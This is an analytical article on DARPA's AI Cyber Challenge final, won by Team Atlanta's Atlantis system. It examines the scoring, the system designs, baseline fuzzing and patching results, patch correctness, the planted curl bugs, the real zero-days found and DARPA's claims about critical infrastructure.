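# What Team Atlanta's AIxCC win showed about AI capabilities in cybersecurity

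## The competition and how Team Atlanta won it

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition, held from 2023 to 2025, to build cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), which are programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut the field to seven. On August 8, 2025, DARPA named Team Atlanta the winner of the final, with a prize of $4 million. The team's members come from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Their CRS is called Atlantis.

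The competition dealt with open-source software, which much critical infrastructure depends on. DARPA argued in its announcement of the result, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), that current methods of finding and patching flaws are slow and expensive, and that there are too few skilled people to do the work.

DARPA had run a similar competition, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. Its autonomous systems attacked and defended small compiled programs on an artificial platform. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), explains that AIxCC instead used the source code of real projects, had no attacks between teams, and built on large language models (LLMs).

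### What the systems had to do

The scored round opened on June 26, 2025, and ran for 142.7 hours, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest analysis of the final so far. Members of Team Atlanta and of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition, helped write the paper, so it is well informed but not independent. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial LLMs. DARPA cut off the teams' access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened, so nobody could restart a stalled system or correct a mistake.

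Each CRS received 53 tasks, up to eight at a time, and 48 of them counted towards the score. Those 48 came from 24 projects in C or Java, ranging from libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads photo metadata, to Wireshark, a 4.9-million-line network analyser. In 16 "full-scan" tasks, the system had twelve hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, called "delta scans", it had six hours to find what a particular code change had broken.

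The organisers had planted 63 bugs in these projects, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most of these synthetic vulnerabilities were new bugs modelled on old ones, because an LLM might have memorised a published bug from its training data. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by curl's lead developer on daniel.haxx.se, describes some that were planted in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. One was a crude null-pointer error in the handler for a made-up protocol, "totallyfineprotocl". Another copied a web server's "X-Powered-by" header into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, so any longer header would overwrite neighbouring memory. The systems could also score with zero-days, which are real, previously unreported bugs.

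To prove a bug, a CRS had to submit a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that makes the program crash or misbehave every time. A PoV is much less than a working attack because it need not give anyone control of the program or access to its data. The CRS submitted the input for use with a harness, a small program that passes test data to one part of the software. The organisers supplied the harnesses for all scored tasks, taking most of them from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz relies on fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find those that make it fail.

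This set-up spared the systems a lot of work that a human researcher would have to do, such as working out how to build the software and where outside data enters it. It also determined what counted as a vulnerability. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines one as a flaw that enables a crash reachable through a harness, so a flaw that no harness could reach earned nothing, however dangerous it was.

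### How the scoring worked

A system could earn points for four kinds of submission:

- A PoV was worth up to 2 points.
- A patch, meaning a change to the source code that removes the bug and keeps the program working, was worth up to 6.
- The organisers also sent out 13 bug reports in the style of an automatic code checker, five of them false. Judging one correctly was worth up to 1 point.
- A bundle linked a PoV, a patch or one of those reports as concerning the same vulnerability. Linking a PoV to its patch added half their combined value, and including the matching report added 3 more. A wrong link turned the bundle's value negative.

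The first three lost value with time. The multiplier was 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time), so a submission was worth its full value at the start of a task and half that at the deadline.

Suppose a CRS submits a PoV and a working patch one hour into a six-hour task. With five hours left, the multiplier is 0.5 + 5/12, or about 0.917, so the PoV earns 1.83 points and the patch 5.5. A correct bundle adds half of their sum, 3.67, for a total of 11. If the CRS pairs the patch with the wrong PoV, it loses 3.67 points instead and ends with a third of that total. With a correct bundle, the patch accounts for three quarters of the points, 5.5 directly and 2.75 through the bundle. A system that only found bugs could earn at most 2 points for each, while one that also fixed the bug and linked the patch to the PoV immediately could earn 12.

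DARPA then multiplied the total for each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. The fourth power keeps the penalty mild unless accuracy is low. A team loses 0.01% of its score for the task at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, and about 13% at 40%. If the system in the example had also sent three useless patches, half of its six submissions would have been wrong and its 11 points would have fallen to 10.3.

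A second PoV for the same bug scored no points but did not reduce a team's accuracy, whereas a superfluous patch did. DARPA tested each patch against every PoV for that bug from all seven teams and the organisers, so a patch that blocked only the one input its team knew about would usually fail. Teams could also submit a patch without a PoV of their own, and DARPA tested it the same way.

### How Atlantis works

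Long unattended operation shaped the design of Atlantis. In its own account of the final, Team Atlanta calls robustness the first priority and tells of a close call. A few hours before the submission deadline, a test showed that Atlantis would not write patches for any file with "fuzz" in its path, a shortcut meant to leave the harnesses alone. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" into the names of their test projects. (As it turned out, the projects in the final did not have that prefix.)

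Team Atlanta guarded against failure mainly by building several bug-finding systems that shared little code and used different methods, so that one could fail without stopping the others. Kim and colleagues describe how a task passes through these systems.

When a task arrives, Atlantis starts a separate manager on dedicated machines. The manager builds the software, locates the harnesses and sets aside part of the remaining budget. Atlantis-Multilang then searches for bugs, alongside Atlantis-C if the project is in C or Atlantis-Java if it is in Java. Atlantis-C compiles the software in several special ways to get detailed feedback from each run. This approach is powerful but can break on an unusual project. Atlantis-Multilang doesn't change the normal build and uses LLMs more heavily.

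All three rely on fuzzers. A fuzzer alters existing inputs more or less at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Atlantis-C runs several at once and passes useful inputs between them, because different fuzzers do well on different programs. Atlantis-Java steers its fuzzer towards risky operations, such as assembling a database query, where many Java vulnerabilities arise. Team Atlanta also uses concolic execution for both languages, which records the conditions an input meets as it runs through the program and calculates a new input that would take another branch.

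A fuzzer's random changes rarely produce a valid PDF file or get past a checksum, so LLMs read the harness, infer what format it expects, and write scripts that generate well-formed inputs for the fuzzer to alter.

Another part of Atlantis doesn't rely on a fuzzer finding bugs by chance. It uses LLM agents, which are models that can use tools and act on the results over many steps. The agents trace the path from the harness into the code, identify places that look vulnerable and write an input meant to trigger a crash there. If the attempt fails, the input may still have come close, so Atlantis gives it to the fuzzers as a starting point.

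Every crash goes back to the manager, which reruns the input in a copy of the organisers' environment. In a delta scan, it also checks that the old version of the code does not crash. It discards repeats by comparing the chain of function calls at the crash with those from earlier crashes, then submits the PoV and requests a patch.

Several patching agents (eight by Zhang and colleagues' count), including the public coding agents Aider and SWE-Agent, then try to fix the bug. They differ in how they gather code and plan a repair. Atlantis compiles each proposed patch, reruns the PoV against it and runs the project's own tests where it can. It stops at the first patch that passes. A small Llama model that the team had trained to fetch relevant code helped the agents. *AIxCC finals* (2025), in which the eventual runner-up, Trail of Bits, compares the entries, describes Team Atlanta as apparently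 the only finalist to use a custom model of this kind.

A patch can pass these checks without being correct. For example, wrapping a Java program's entry point in code that catches and ignores every error would stop the crash but leave the bug in place. A patch is semantically incorrect if it passes the automatic tests but fails to fix the bug properly or breaks something else. Such patches were still common enough to matter in the final.

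Team Atlanta also decided, after much debate, never to submit a patch without a PoV, although Atlantis could write such patches. Theori, which came third, took the risk of submitting them, and three were correct. Its overall accuracy was 44%, against 91% for Team Atlanta.

Kim and colleagues count 118 PoVs from Atlantis in the competition's logs that passed automatic checking, including repeats. Atlantis-Multilang, the cautious design, produced 84 of them. This breakdown is rough because the logs are incomplete and do not exactly match the official scores.

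### The result

Team Atlanta finished with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, a New York security company, and 210.7 for Theori, a US and South Korean team. In the table below, the points come from the scoreboard in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Andrew Carney, the programme manager, and the bug counts and spending come from Kim and colleagues. The table leaves out the small scores for judging bug reports and the deductions for inaccuracy, so its columns do not quite add up to the totals.

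| Team | Total | PoVs | Patches | Bundles | Bugs found | Spent in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 136.4 | 43 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 65.3 | 28 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 53.6 | 34 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 28.3 | 28 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 28 | $57,800 |
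| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 41 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1 | $7,800 |

42-b3yond-6ug found 41 bugs, only two fewer than Team Atlanta, but came sixth. The two teams finished 288 points apart, and discovery accounts for about 9 points of that gap, while patches and bundles account for 282. Some of the gap came from a fault in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission code, which lost the team most of its patch points. The final score therefore mostly measures who could repeatedly find a bug, fix it and match the two over six days, and is a poor measure of who was best at finding vulnerabilities.

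Accuracy also decided second place, which went to Trail of Bits. Theori led Trail of Bits 227 points to 220 before the deductions, but the accuracy multiplier took 16 points from Theori and less than one from Trail of Bits.

Team Atlanta also spent the most. Zhang and colleagues report that it earned 3.8 points per thousand dollars, compared with 5.5 for Trail of Bits and 6.6 for Theori. The rules did not reward spending less, and Team Atlanta's engineers aimed to use as much of the budget as they could.

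### How many bugs, and at what cost

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43. Patches took 45 minutes on average and ranged from one line to more than 300, with the longest coming from Trail of Bits (2025). The systems also found several zero-days.

In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first gave the total as 70, and the resulting figures of 77% and 61% still circulate. DARPA's corrected announcement wrongly describes the 68% as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified"; the 43 patched bugs are 80% of those found. In the semifinal, teams had found 37% of the planted bugs and patched 25%.

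DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 "per competition task", the best-known cost figure from the competition, and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides more precisely call it the cost per "task success", meaning any PoV, patch, report assessment or bundle. A single bug could therefore count three or four times for one team, and again for each of the other six, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing one bug.

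Even that does not explain a figure as low as $152. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which at $152 per success implies some 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' submission counts include only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, which would put the cost at around $830 each. Duplicate PoVs are the most likely explanation for the difference. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 PoVs for one bug before its system failed, and none counted as inaccurate. DARPA has not confirmed how it counted successes, and as of March 2026 AIxCC's *Data Explorer* still listed the full data as "coming soon".

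Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 distinct bugs gives about $6,600 per bug. That is a fair measure of the cost per bug for the competition as a whole, but it includes the cost of finding the same bug up to seven times, because the teams worked separately. Running only Atlantis would have cost about $2,400 for each of its 43 bugs, and running only Theori's system would have cost about $940 for each of its 34. Both figures include patching.

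All of these figures leave out development. Each finalist could use $100,000 of cloud computing and $150,000 of LLM credits while preparing for the final. The figures also exclude the work of dozens of engineers over two years.

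## What the scores say about AI: a turning point, or good engineering on moderate bugs

DARPA's claim that the final was a turning point for cyber defence rests mostly on how much the systems improved in a year, from finding 37% of the planted bugs to finding 86%. The teams did best on C code in the semifinal, but DARPA reported similar success in C and Java by the final.

Experts also changed their minds. Kathleen Fisher, director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, recalled in the agency's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that the teams began as sceptics who expected traditional program analysis to win. They learned how much AI could add while building their systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, who was on the team that won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, described "a massive shift" in what he thought possible.

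Andrew Carney put most weight on automated patching, arguing that plenty of people were already working on automated bug-finding and that patching was the gap. On that view, the important result is that programs wrote working fixes for large, unfamiliar codebases without help.

The jump from 37% to 86% is not a controlled measurement, though, because the rules, resources and models all changed between the two rounds. In the semifinal, a team needed its own PoV to score a patch, which Zhang and colleagues say held back systems that were better at patching than at discovery. The final dropped that rule. It also let each team run its own cloud set-up instead of using a restricted sandbox, and the finalists got three unscored practice rounds. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave each team $5,000 in model credits for the semifinal; for the final, each company gave each team $50,000. The models had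 changed too. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* lists o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, among those the top three teams used.

The percentages combine the effects of better models, bigger budgets, and a friendlier format, and only the first is part of what DARPA wants to show. They also pool the bugs found by every team, while the best single system, Atlantis, found 43.

The 45-minute average for a patch, which Fisher called "game changing", is not directly comparable to how long hospitals take to patch. Jennifer Roberts, a director at ARPA-H, told reporters that the healthcare sector takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability. A CRS had finished once it submitted a change to the code, but a hospital also has to wait for its supplier to release the fix, and then install it on machines that may be in use around the clock.

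### Why Atlantis won by so much

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits levelled off after the third phase and Theori after the fourth. Atlantis scored in all seven, so it built much of its lead while its closest rivals were barely running.

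The most likely cause is a Wireshark task in the third phase, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. That was enough to crash a system that didn't manage its disks carefully. This is partly guesswork, because the teams sent the organisers only some of their logs. Theori's logs show its system still making model calls for first-phase tasks during the third phase, so it may not have been cleaning up after earlier tasks.

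Other teams had more mundane problems. The machine that scheduled Lacrosse's work ran out of memory and never recovered, and Shellphish set its LLM budget wrongly. Even Atlantis failed silently on every task from Apache POI, a Java library for Office files, which contained seven of the 23 planted Java bugs.

Rewarding reliability is fair, because a CRS left running on real software has to keep working when the disk fills up. But Team Atlanta's 173-point lead over Trail of Bits is weak evidence of how much better its AI was.

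### How far ordinary tools would have got

To see how hard the planted bugs were, Zhang and colleagues tried some basic techniques on them. The first was parallel fuzzing, in which several fuzzers run at once and share useful inputs, with no LLM involved. It found 34 of the 63 bugs, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

They then tested two simple patching agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly fixed 33 bugs. MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents inside Atlantis, fixed 31. Together, the two agents fixed 36 different bugs, compared with 43 for all seven finalists combined.

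These baselines ran in ideal conditions. The researchers ran each technique three times and combined the results. The fuzzers didn't have to share machines with up to eight tasks for six days, and the patching agents didn't have to find the bugs first. The numbers therefore show what the techniques can do, and a team that had entered with nothing else would probably have scored well below them. (They could also be too low, since a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more.)

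The organisers made some of the bugs easy on purpose. According to their notes, the five in shadowsocks, a network proxy, were there mainly to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. All were the same mistake repeated in one long function.

Members of the Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse teams also helped write the paper, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the work. None of the authors gains much from showing that a plain fuzzer could find half the bugs, which makes that result easier to believe. Their explanation of what the systems missed deserves more suspicion, because they mostly blame infrastructure slips rather than a lack of ability, but the details are fairly convincing. One bug in systemd, a core component of Linux, crashes the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input only once discarded valid PoVs. Another, in the video decoder dav1d, showed up only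 with a particular error detector switched on, and Trail of Bits was the only team to handle it.

### What the systems added

The finalists found 22 bugs that parallel fuzzing could not, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of them came from delta scans, where the code change narrowed the search.

Triggering many of these bugs required an input with a complicated format. One bug in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, required a PDF containing a form in XFA, an XML-based format. An LLM-written script could generate such a file.

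In other cases the input had to satisfy some logical condition. A bug in Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, let a path point outside its intended folder, but only if the path was URL-encoded. The code cleaned up the path before decoding it, so the cleanup missed an encoded "../". A fuzzer gets little feedback as it nears such an input, whereas a model can read the code and see that the decoding comes after the cleanup.

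Zhang and colleagues credit LLMs for most of this improvement. Their best evidence is Fuzzing Brain, which found several of the 22 by adding only LLM-generated inputs to ordinary parallel fuzzing. Team Atlanta makes a similar case for Java in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, concluding that running its fuzzer on more machines would not be enough. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the systems with individual components switched off, so nobody can say how many of the 22 each technique accounts for.

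The systems also produced correct patches for 16 bugs that neither simple agent patched correctly. Two were in Mongoose, an embedded web server. Its build combines many source files into one, but crash reports still name the original files. The simple agents fixed the original files but not the combined file, which is the one that runs.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

If repair is the real advance, as Carney argued, then the quality of the patches matters more than the number of bugs found. The evidence for patch quality is weaker. Reviewers found that 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check (38%) were semantically incorrect, as were 26 of the 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%).

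Some of these patches hid the symptom, for example by capping the number of times a loop could run without fixing the error that made it endless. Others broke something that the tests didn't cover. A patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave edge pixels the wrong colours. A patch for shadowsocks added a "break" statement that made part of the encoding code unreachable.

Team Atlanta's patch accuracy was 84% and Trail of Bits' was 79%. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct, perhaps because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. Theori's accuracy was 32% and Fuzzing Brain's was 23%, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks.

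The comparison with the simple agents is rough because human reviewers caught those agents' errors, while the teams' figures come from the competition's count of correct and incorrect submissions. The finalists also patched mainly the bugs they had triggered, which may have been easier to fix. Still, a maintainer has to read every patch from the winning system if about one in six is wrong.

Nine bugs that a simple agent could fix got no correct patch from any finalist. In one case, Atlantis had a limit of 30 minutes per bug, and building Wireshark used up most of it. Other bugs seem to have been beyond the agents of 2025. On the Java task *Arch Assembly Full*, five teams scored PoVs but none scored a patch. Seven Java bugs got no correct patch from anyone, including the simple agents, and four of those were infinite loops. Most patching agents start from a crash report that points to the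 faulty line, and an infinite loop doesn't produce a clean one.

### Were the curl bugs too easy?

In October 2025, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the bugs planted in his project were "rather straight forward" and that he suspected lots of current tools could find them. He added that he hadn't looked much at the other projects.

Stenberg described the curl tasks by number, and readers can check how each one went in the organisers' notes. His Task 9 is AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V2*, Task 10 is *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned*, Task 20 is *Dictionaries and leap seconds*, and Task 24 is *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3*.

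| Task | Planted bug | What it takes to trigger it | Teams that scored a PoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Null pointer in a made-up protocol | Four fixed replies from the server | 1 |
| 10 | Overflow in the X-Powered-By header | A value longer than 64 characters | 3 |
| 10 | Null pointer in a made-up protocol | A reply encrypted with AES | 0 |
| 20 | Formatting bug in a login message; array error on leap seconds | A username with formatting codes; a file dated to a leap second | 5 (either bug) |
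| 24 | Null pointer in a made-up protocol | Replies altered by a chain of byte operations | 0 |

(Task 44, the fifth, puzzled Stenberg because it listed no bugs. It was probably one of the eight tasks where the organisers planted nothing and waited to see whether the systems would find zero-days.)

The two bugs that nobody triggered are the ones Zhang and colleagues call cu3▲07, in Task 24, and cu4▲08, in Task 10. To Stenberg they looked like near copies of Task 9, and the faulty line is much the same, but it is harder to reach. In Task 24, curl sends data through a series of steps, such as flipping certain bits in every byte, and expects the server to send back the result. A real server could easily do this as the data arrived. A harness takes the whole conversation in advance, so the system has to predict the right reply for each step and write them all beforehand. The bug in Task 10 needs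 only one transformation, but it is AES encryption, a standard cipher, and the organisers rated it "maniac difficulty".

A few lines of Python can do AES encryption, and most of the systems had their models write Python scripts to generate inputs, so those systems had the means to solve the problem. But Zhang and colleagues report that the models kept hallucinating on these calculations and needed tools to check their work.

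One team scored a patch for Task 24, although no team had triggered the bug. Its system had apparently recognised the flaw from the code, much as Stenberg did. So his objection holds for someone reading the source, but the competition mostly rewarded the harder job of building an input that reaches the flaw. Stenberg himself raised another difficulty, that tools report so many other potential issues. ZeroPath, one of the products he had in mind, had recently sent curl more than 600, and a CRS has to work out which ones are real.

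His complaint fits the overflow in Task 10 better. The organisers called that overflow easy to trigger, but only three of the seven teams triggered it.

### The model or the tools around it

The finalists disagreed about how much of the work to give to the model. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits sorted them into three groups, based on interviews. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Lacrosse, which finished second, fifth and seventh, had added LLMs to conventional tools. Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which finished third and fourth, had put the LLM first and used conventional tools as a check or fallback. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug, which finished first and sixth, had mixed the two approaches. None of the three designs consistently placed above the others in the final ranking.

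Every finalist relied on a language model to write its fixes, so the dispute is mainly over AI's role in finding bugs rather than patching them.

Team Atlanta concluded that "AI alone isn't enough" and that traditional program analysis remains essential, though making the existing tools handle large programs took a lot of work. It also found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, often beat larger ones on the team's specialised tasks. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* supports running the code as well as reading it. It uses an AIxCC bug in Little CMS, a colour-management library, to show how an AI audit of source code alone can miss a flaw spread across several stages of execution.

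The results of the team 42-b3yond-6ug are perhaps the best evidence for the good-engineering view. The team found bugs mostly by conventional fuzzing and used LLMs in supporting roles, such as writing starting inputs. It spent about $1,100 on models and found 41 bugs, while Team Atlanta spent $29,400 and found 43. The planted C bugs suited fuzzers unusually well, so Team Atlanta's lead might have been larger on a harder set of bugs.

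Theori took the opposite view. Nighswander told Infosecurity Magazine that its CRS would still function "even if you took out the non-AI part". Theori (2025) describes how the system finds bugs. Models and a conventional code checker, Infer, first produce a huge list of suspected bugs, and about 99.9% of Infer's reports are false alarms. A model then scores each suspected bug for about a tenth of a cent. An agent examines the most promising fifth at around 50 cents each, and another agent tries to write a PoV for those that remain. None of these steps requires a fuzzer, although Theori also ran fuzzers, which sometimes turned an agent's failed attempt into a crash before the agent could.

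Theori still needed engineering, however, even though it could do without fuzzing. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains that, in theory, most of the team's agents needed only a command line and a way to write files. In practice, an agent might search the whole Linux source code for the word "main" and fill its memory with nine megabytes of results. The team therefore built narrow tools for looking up a definition or finding where the code uses a function, and choosing these tools took more time than any other part of developing the agents. The main failures the team had to fix were also in this supporting code.

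The two positions are closer than they sound, because both teams found that the models of 2025 needed a lot of software around them. They disagreed about whether that software should include a fuzzer.

Another reason Theori put the model first was that its system would improve "for free" as models did. General-purpose models have since become much better at this work. Zhang and colleagues point to "striking performance in bug finding and repair" in early 2026, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a Team Atlanta evaluation of coding agents as patchers. They expect stronger models to make the next CRSs simpler and more autonomous. They also expect conventional tools to remain useful, because models still hallucinate and can give different answers to the same question. Running a suspected PoV is an easy way to check whether it works.

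Some evidence from curl suggests that specialised engineering still matters. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reported six bugs to the project in August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had, by its account, found none. The curl project fixed all six. AISLE has also argued that the problem is mainly one of engineering, because small models can outperform much larger ones on well-defined security tasks. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, and all six bugs are rated low severity. AISLE attributes the low ratings to how well engineered curl is, which also makes curl an unusual place to compare tools.

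## The real vulnerabilities and their value for critical infrastructure

All seven finalists also found zero-days. These matter more to people outside the competition than the planted bugs do, because they were in software already in use. The three published counts of these zero-days differ.

DARPA announced 18 real vulnerabilities on the day it named the winner. Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' database, later listed 25 in ten projects. The highest count comes from the people who reported the bugs to the projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brought in a non-profit, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which chose the security firm Ada Logics to check each bug before it was reported. Helen Woeste of OSTIF writes in *Hack to the Future* (2026) that Ada Logics reproduced 27.

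| Source | Zero-days | In C | In Java | Patched by the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Woeste, 2026 | 27 | not given | not given | not given |

The figure of 18 was provisional. In the slides from the award ceremony, Carney promised more information "pending disclosure completion". The 18 also included a systemd bug that the maintainers had found and fixed themselves in the meantime.

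Delta scans may explain most of the gap between 18 and 25. At least six of the 25, three in curl and three in PDFBox, came from delta scans, where a bug that was already in the old code could not score. If DARPA counted only bugs that could score, it would have left those six out. This is a guess, because DARPA didn't explain in its announcement how it counted.

The difference between 25 and 27 is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues mention that a few of the "planted" bugs were really zero-days that the organisers had found while preparing the tasks or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz results. Ada Logics may have checked some of those too. But Woeste doesn't list the 27, so nobody outside the process can match them to the 25.

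Woeste names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks, Little CMS, Mongoose, HertzBeat and healthcare-data-harmonization. Those six contain ten of the 25 bugs, and the other 15 are in PDFBox, Apache POI, systemd and Wireshark. Her list is incomplete, since she discusses a finding in POI elsewhere in the article. She may have named only the projects that still had something to fix.

### What the bugs were

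More than half of the 25 vulnerabilities were in two Java libraries that read documents, nine in PDFBox and four in POI. Most of these made the program run out of memory or caused a stack overflow, which happens when a function calls itself so many times that it uses up the memory set aside for calls. Java normally responds by raising an error, so an attacker might take a service offline by sending it a file that triggers the flaw, but could not use the flaw to run their own code.

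The ten C bugs were more varied. Four were integer overflows, in which a calculation gives a number too large for the variable meant to hold it. Mongoose failed to release memory, and systemd and curl each had a bug that made the program abort.

The other three could be more serious: a stack buffer overflow in Wireshark, a heap buffer overflow in curl, and a crash in curl from an invalid memory access. An attacker who controls what a buffer overflow writes into neighbouring memory can sometimes take over the program. Zhang and colleagues withhold the details to protect users of unpatched software, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the three was exploitable.

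All 11 patches DARPA counted were for Java bugs, and three of them came without a PoV. None of the six C bugs it counted got a patch, although memory errors in C are usually more dangerous.

Some of the 27 turned out not to be security problems. Projects often have a threat model, which sets out the attacks they try to withstand. Under POI's threat model, users should "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so an application built on POI has to handle such failures itself, and a file that merely causes one is not a vulnerability in POI. PDFBox, by contrast, later accepted fixes for three failures that the FuzzingBrain team had reported, all triggered by malformed files.

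In other cases, maintainers had fixed the bug before Ada Logics reported it. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given the projects their fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs. OSS-Fuzz had already found one other bug, which the project hadn't fixed yet. She doesn't say how many bugs fell into each group, so we know only that fewer than 27, perhaps far fewer, were both new and relevant to security.

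Woeste suggests that a CRS should check a project's documentation before reporting a bug. The systems had little reason to do so in the final because DARPA defined vulnerabilities broadly.

### One bug from cause to fix

Kim and colleagues describe four zero-days in detail, three in the database engine SQLite and one in Commons Compress. None is among the 25. SQLite was not a target in the final, but Openwall (2024) lists it among the five projects in the semifinal, where Atlantis found the best documented of these bugs. It was the only real bug any team found in that round, and it earned no points because only planted bugs scored.

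The bug is in SQLite's text search module. The module's "trigram" tokenizer splits text into overlapping groups of three characters so that users can search for parts of words. Users setting up a search table can give the tokenizer options as name-value pairs, such as `case_sensitive 1`.

The code reads the list of options in pairs, with the name at position i and the value at position i + 1. It checks that position i is inside the list, but doesn't check position i + 1. If a user writes `tokenize='trigram case_sensitive'` and forgets the value, the list has only one item, at position 0. The code then reads past the end of the list when it looks for the value at position 1.

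SQLite had filled that memory with zeros, so the code gets a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. The program crashes when it tries to read the first character at that address. An attacker would need to be able to run SQL commands, and could only cause a crash.

Atlantis's patch makes SQLite return an error if position i + 1 is outside the list. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* reports that building the software, writing the patch and testing it took about 15 minutes.

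The team also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the crash log, the input and the faulty function, and asked it for a fix. Its patch checked for a null pointer, which stopped the crash, but the code still read past the end of the list.

SQLite's own fix, dated August 6, 2024, stopped the loop one item earlier and returned an error if an item was left over. The maintainer made the same change in two similar functions, which turned out to have a check already, and later replaced all of these changes with a simple test for an odd number of items. Atlantis's patch compares well with this work, though the bug was easy to fix once it was found.

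The other two SQLite bugs were in LSM1, an optional storage extension. One is more serious than the text search bug. LSM1 kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, an error fixed by moving a single line. Kim and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this error to read memory addresses out of the program, which helps in getting past common defences.

According to Google Project Zero (2024), the text search bug also inspired the choice of SQLite as a test for Big Sleep, Google's own bug-finding agent. Big Sleep then found a memory error in SQLite that Google judged exploitable. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

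### The claim about hospitals and utilities

DARPA said the finalists had shown that AI systems could secure the open-source software underlying critical infrastructure, and mentioned financial systems, public utilities and health care. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* made the stronger claim that the competition had shown AI's power to "secure America's hospitals and protect patient data".

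The best argument that these fixes matter for critical infrastructure is that everyone shares the same libraries. A hospital's systems may well contain curl or an XML parser, so a fix in one of those projects eventually helps the hospital. This argument is reasonable, but it applies to nearly any organisation with computers. The final produced very little evidence about hospitals or utilities in particular.

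Three of the 24 scored projects were health-care software. Two of them, dcm4che and Dicoogle, handle medical images, and healthcare-data-harmonization converts health records between formats. The organisers planted no bugs in any of the three, so DARPA's 86% and 68% figures don't cover health-care software. The systems could still look for zero-days in these projects and found one, a stack overflow in healthcare-data-harmonization.

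There was even less for utilities, since none of the scored projects was control software for power or water. The closest to embedded software were FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices, and lwIP, a network library. Both were among the five tasks that came without a harness and were not scored.

Much of the equipment in a hospital or a power station runs on firmware, the software built into a device. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* (2025) argues that the competition's results do not carry over directly to firmware, because it depends on sensors, timers and other hardware that are hard to imitate on an ordinary computer. Existing tools for imitating this hardware need a lot of manual set-up, so fuzzing is of little use for code that only works inside the device.

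A hospital usually can't run a CRS on the closed software it buys either, because the CRS needs source code that the hospital doesn't have. The natural customer is therefore the supplier, which has the code but would first have to prepare the build files and harnesses that OSS-Fuzz supplied in the competition.

DARPA and ARPA-H seem to have recognised that winning systems would not be adopted without further support. ARPA-H had already committed $20 million to prizes and to helping teams bring their technology into use. At the final, the two agencies added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate their technology into real software relevant to infrastructure, which ARPA-H described as "including hospital systems". Neither agency named a product or partner in its announcement.

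### Getting the systems to run elsewhere

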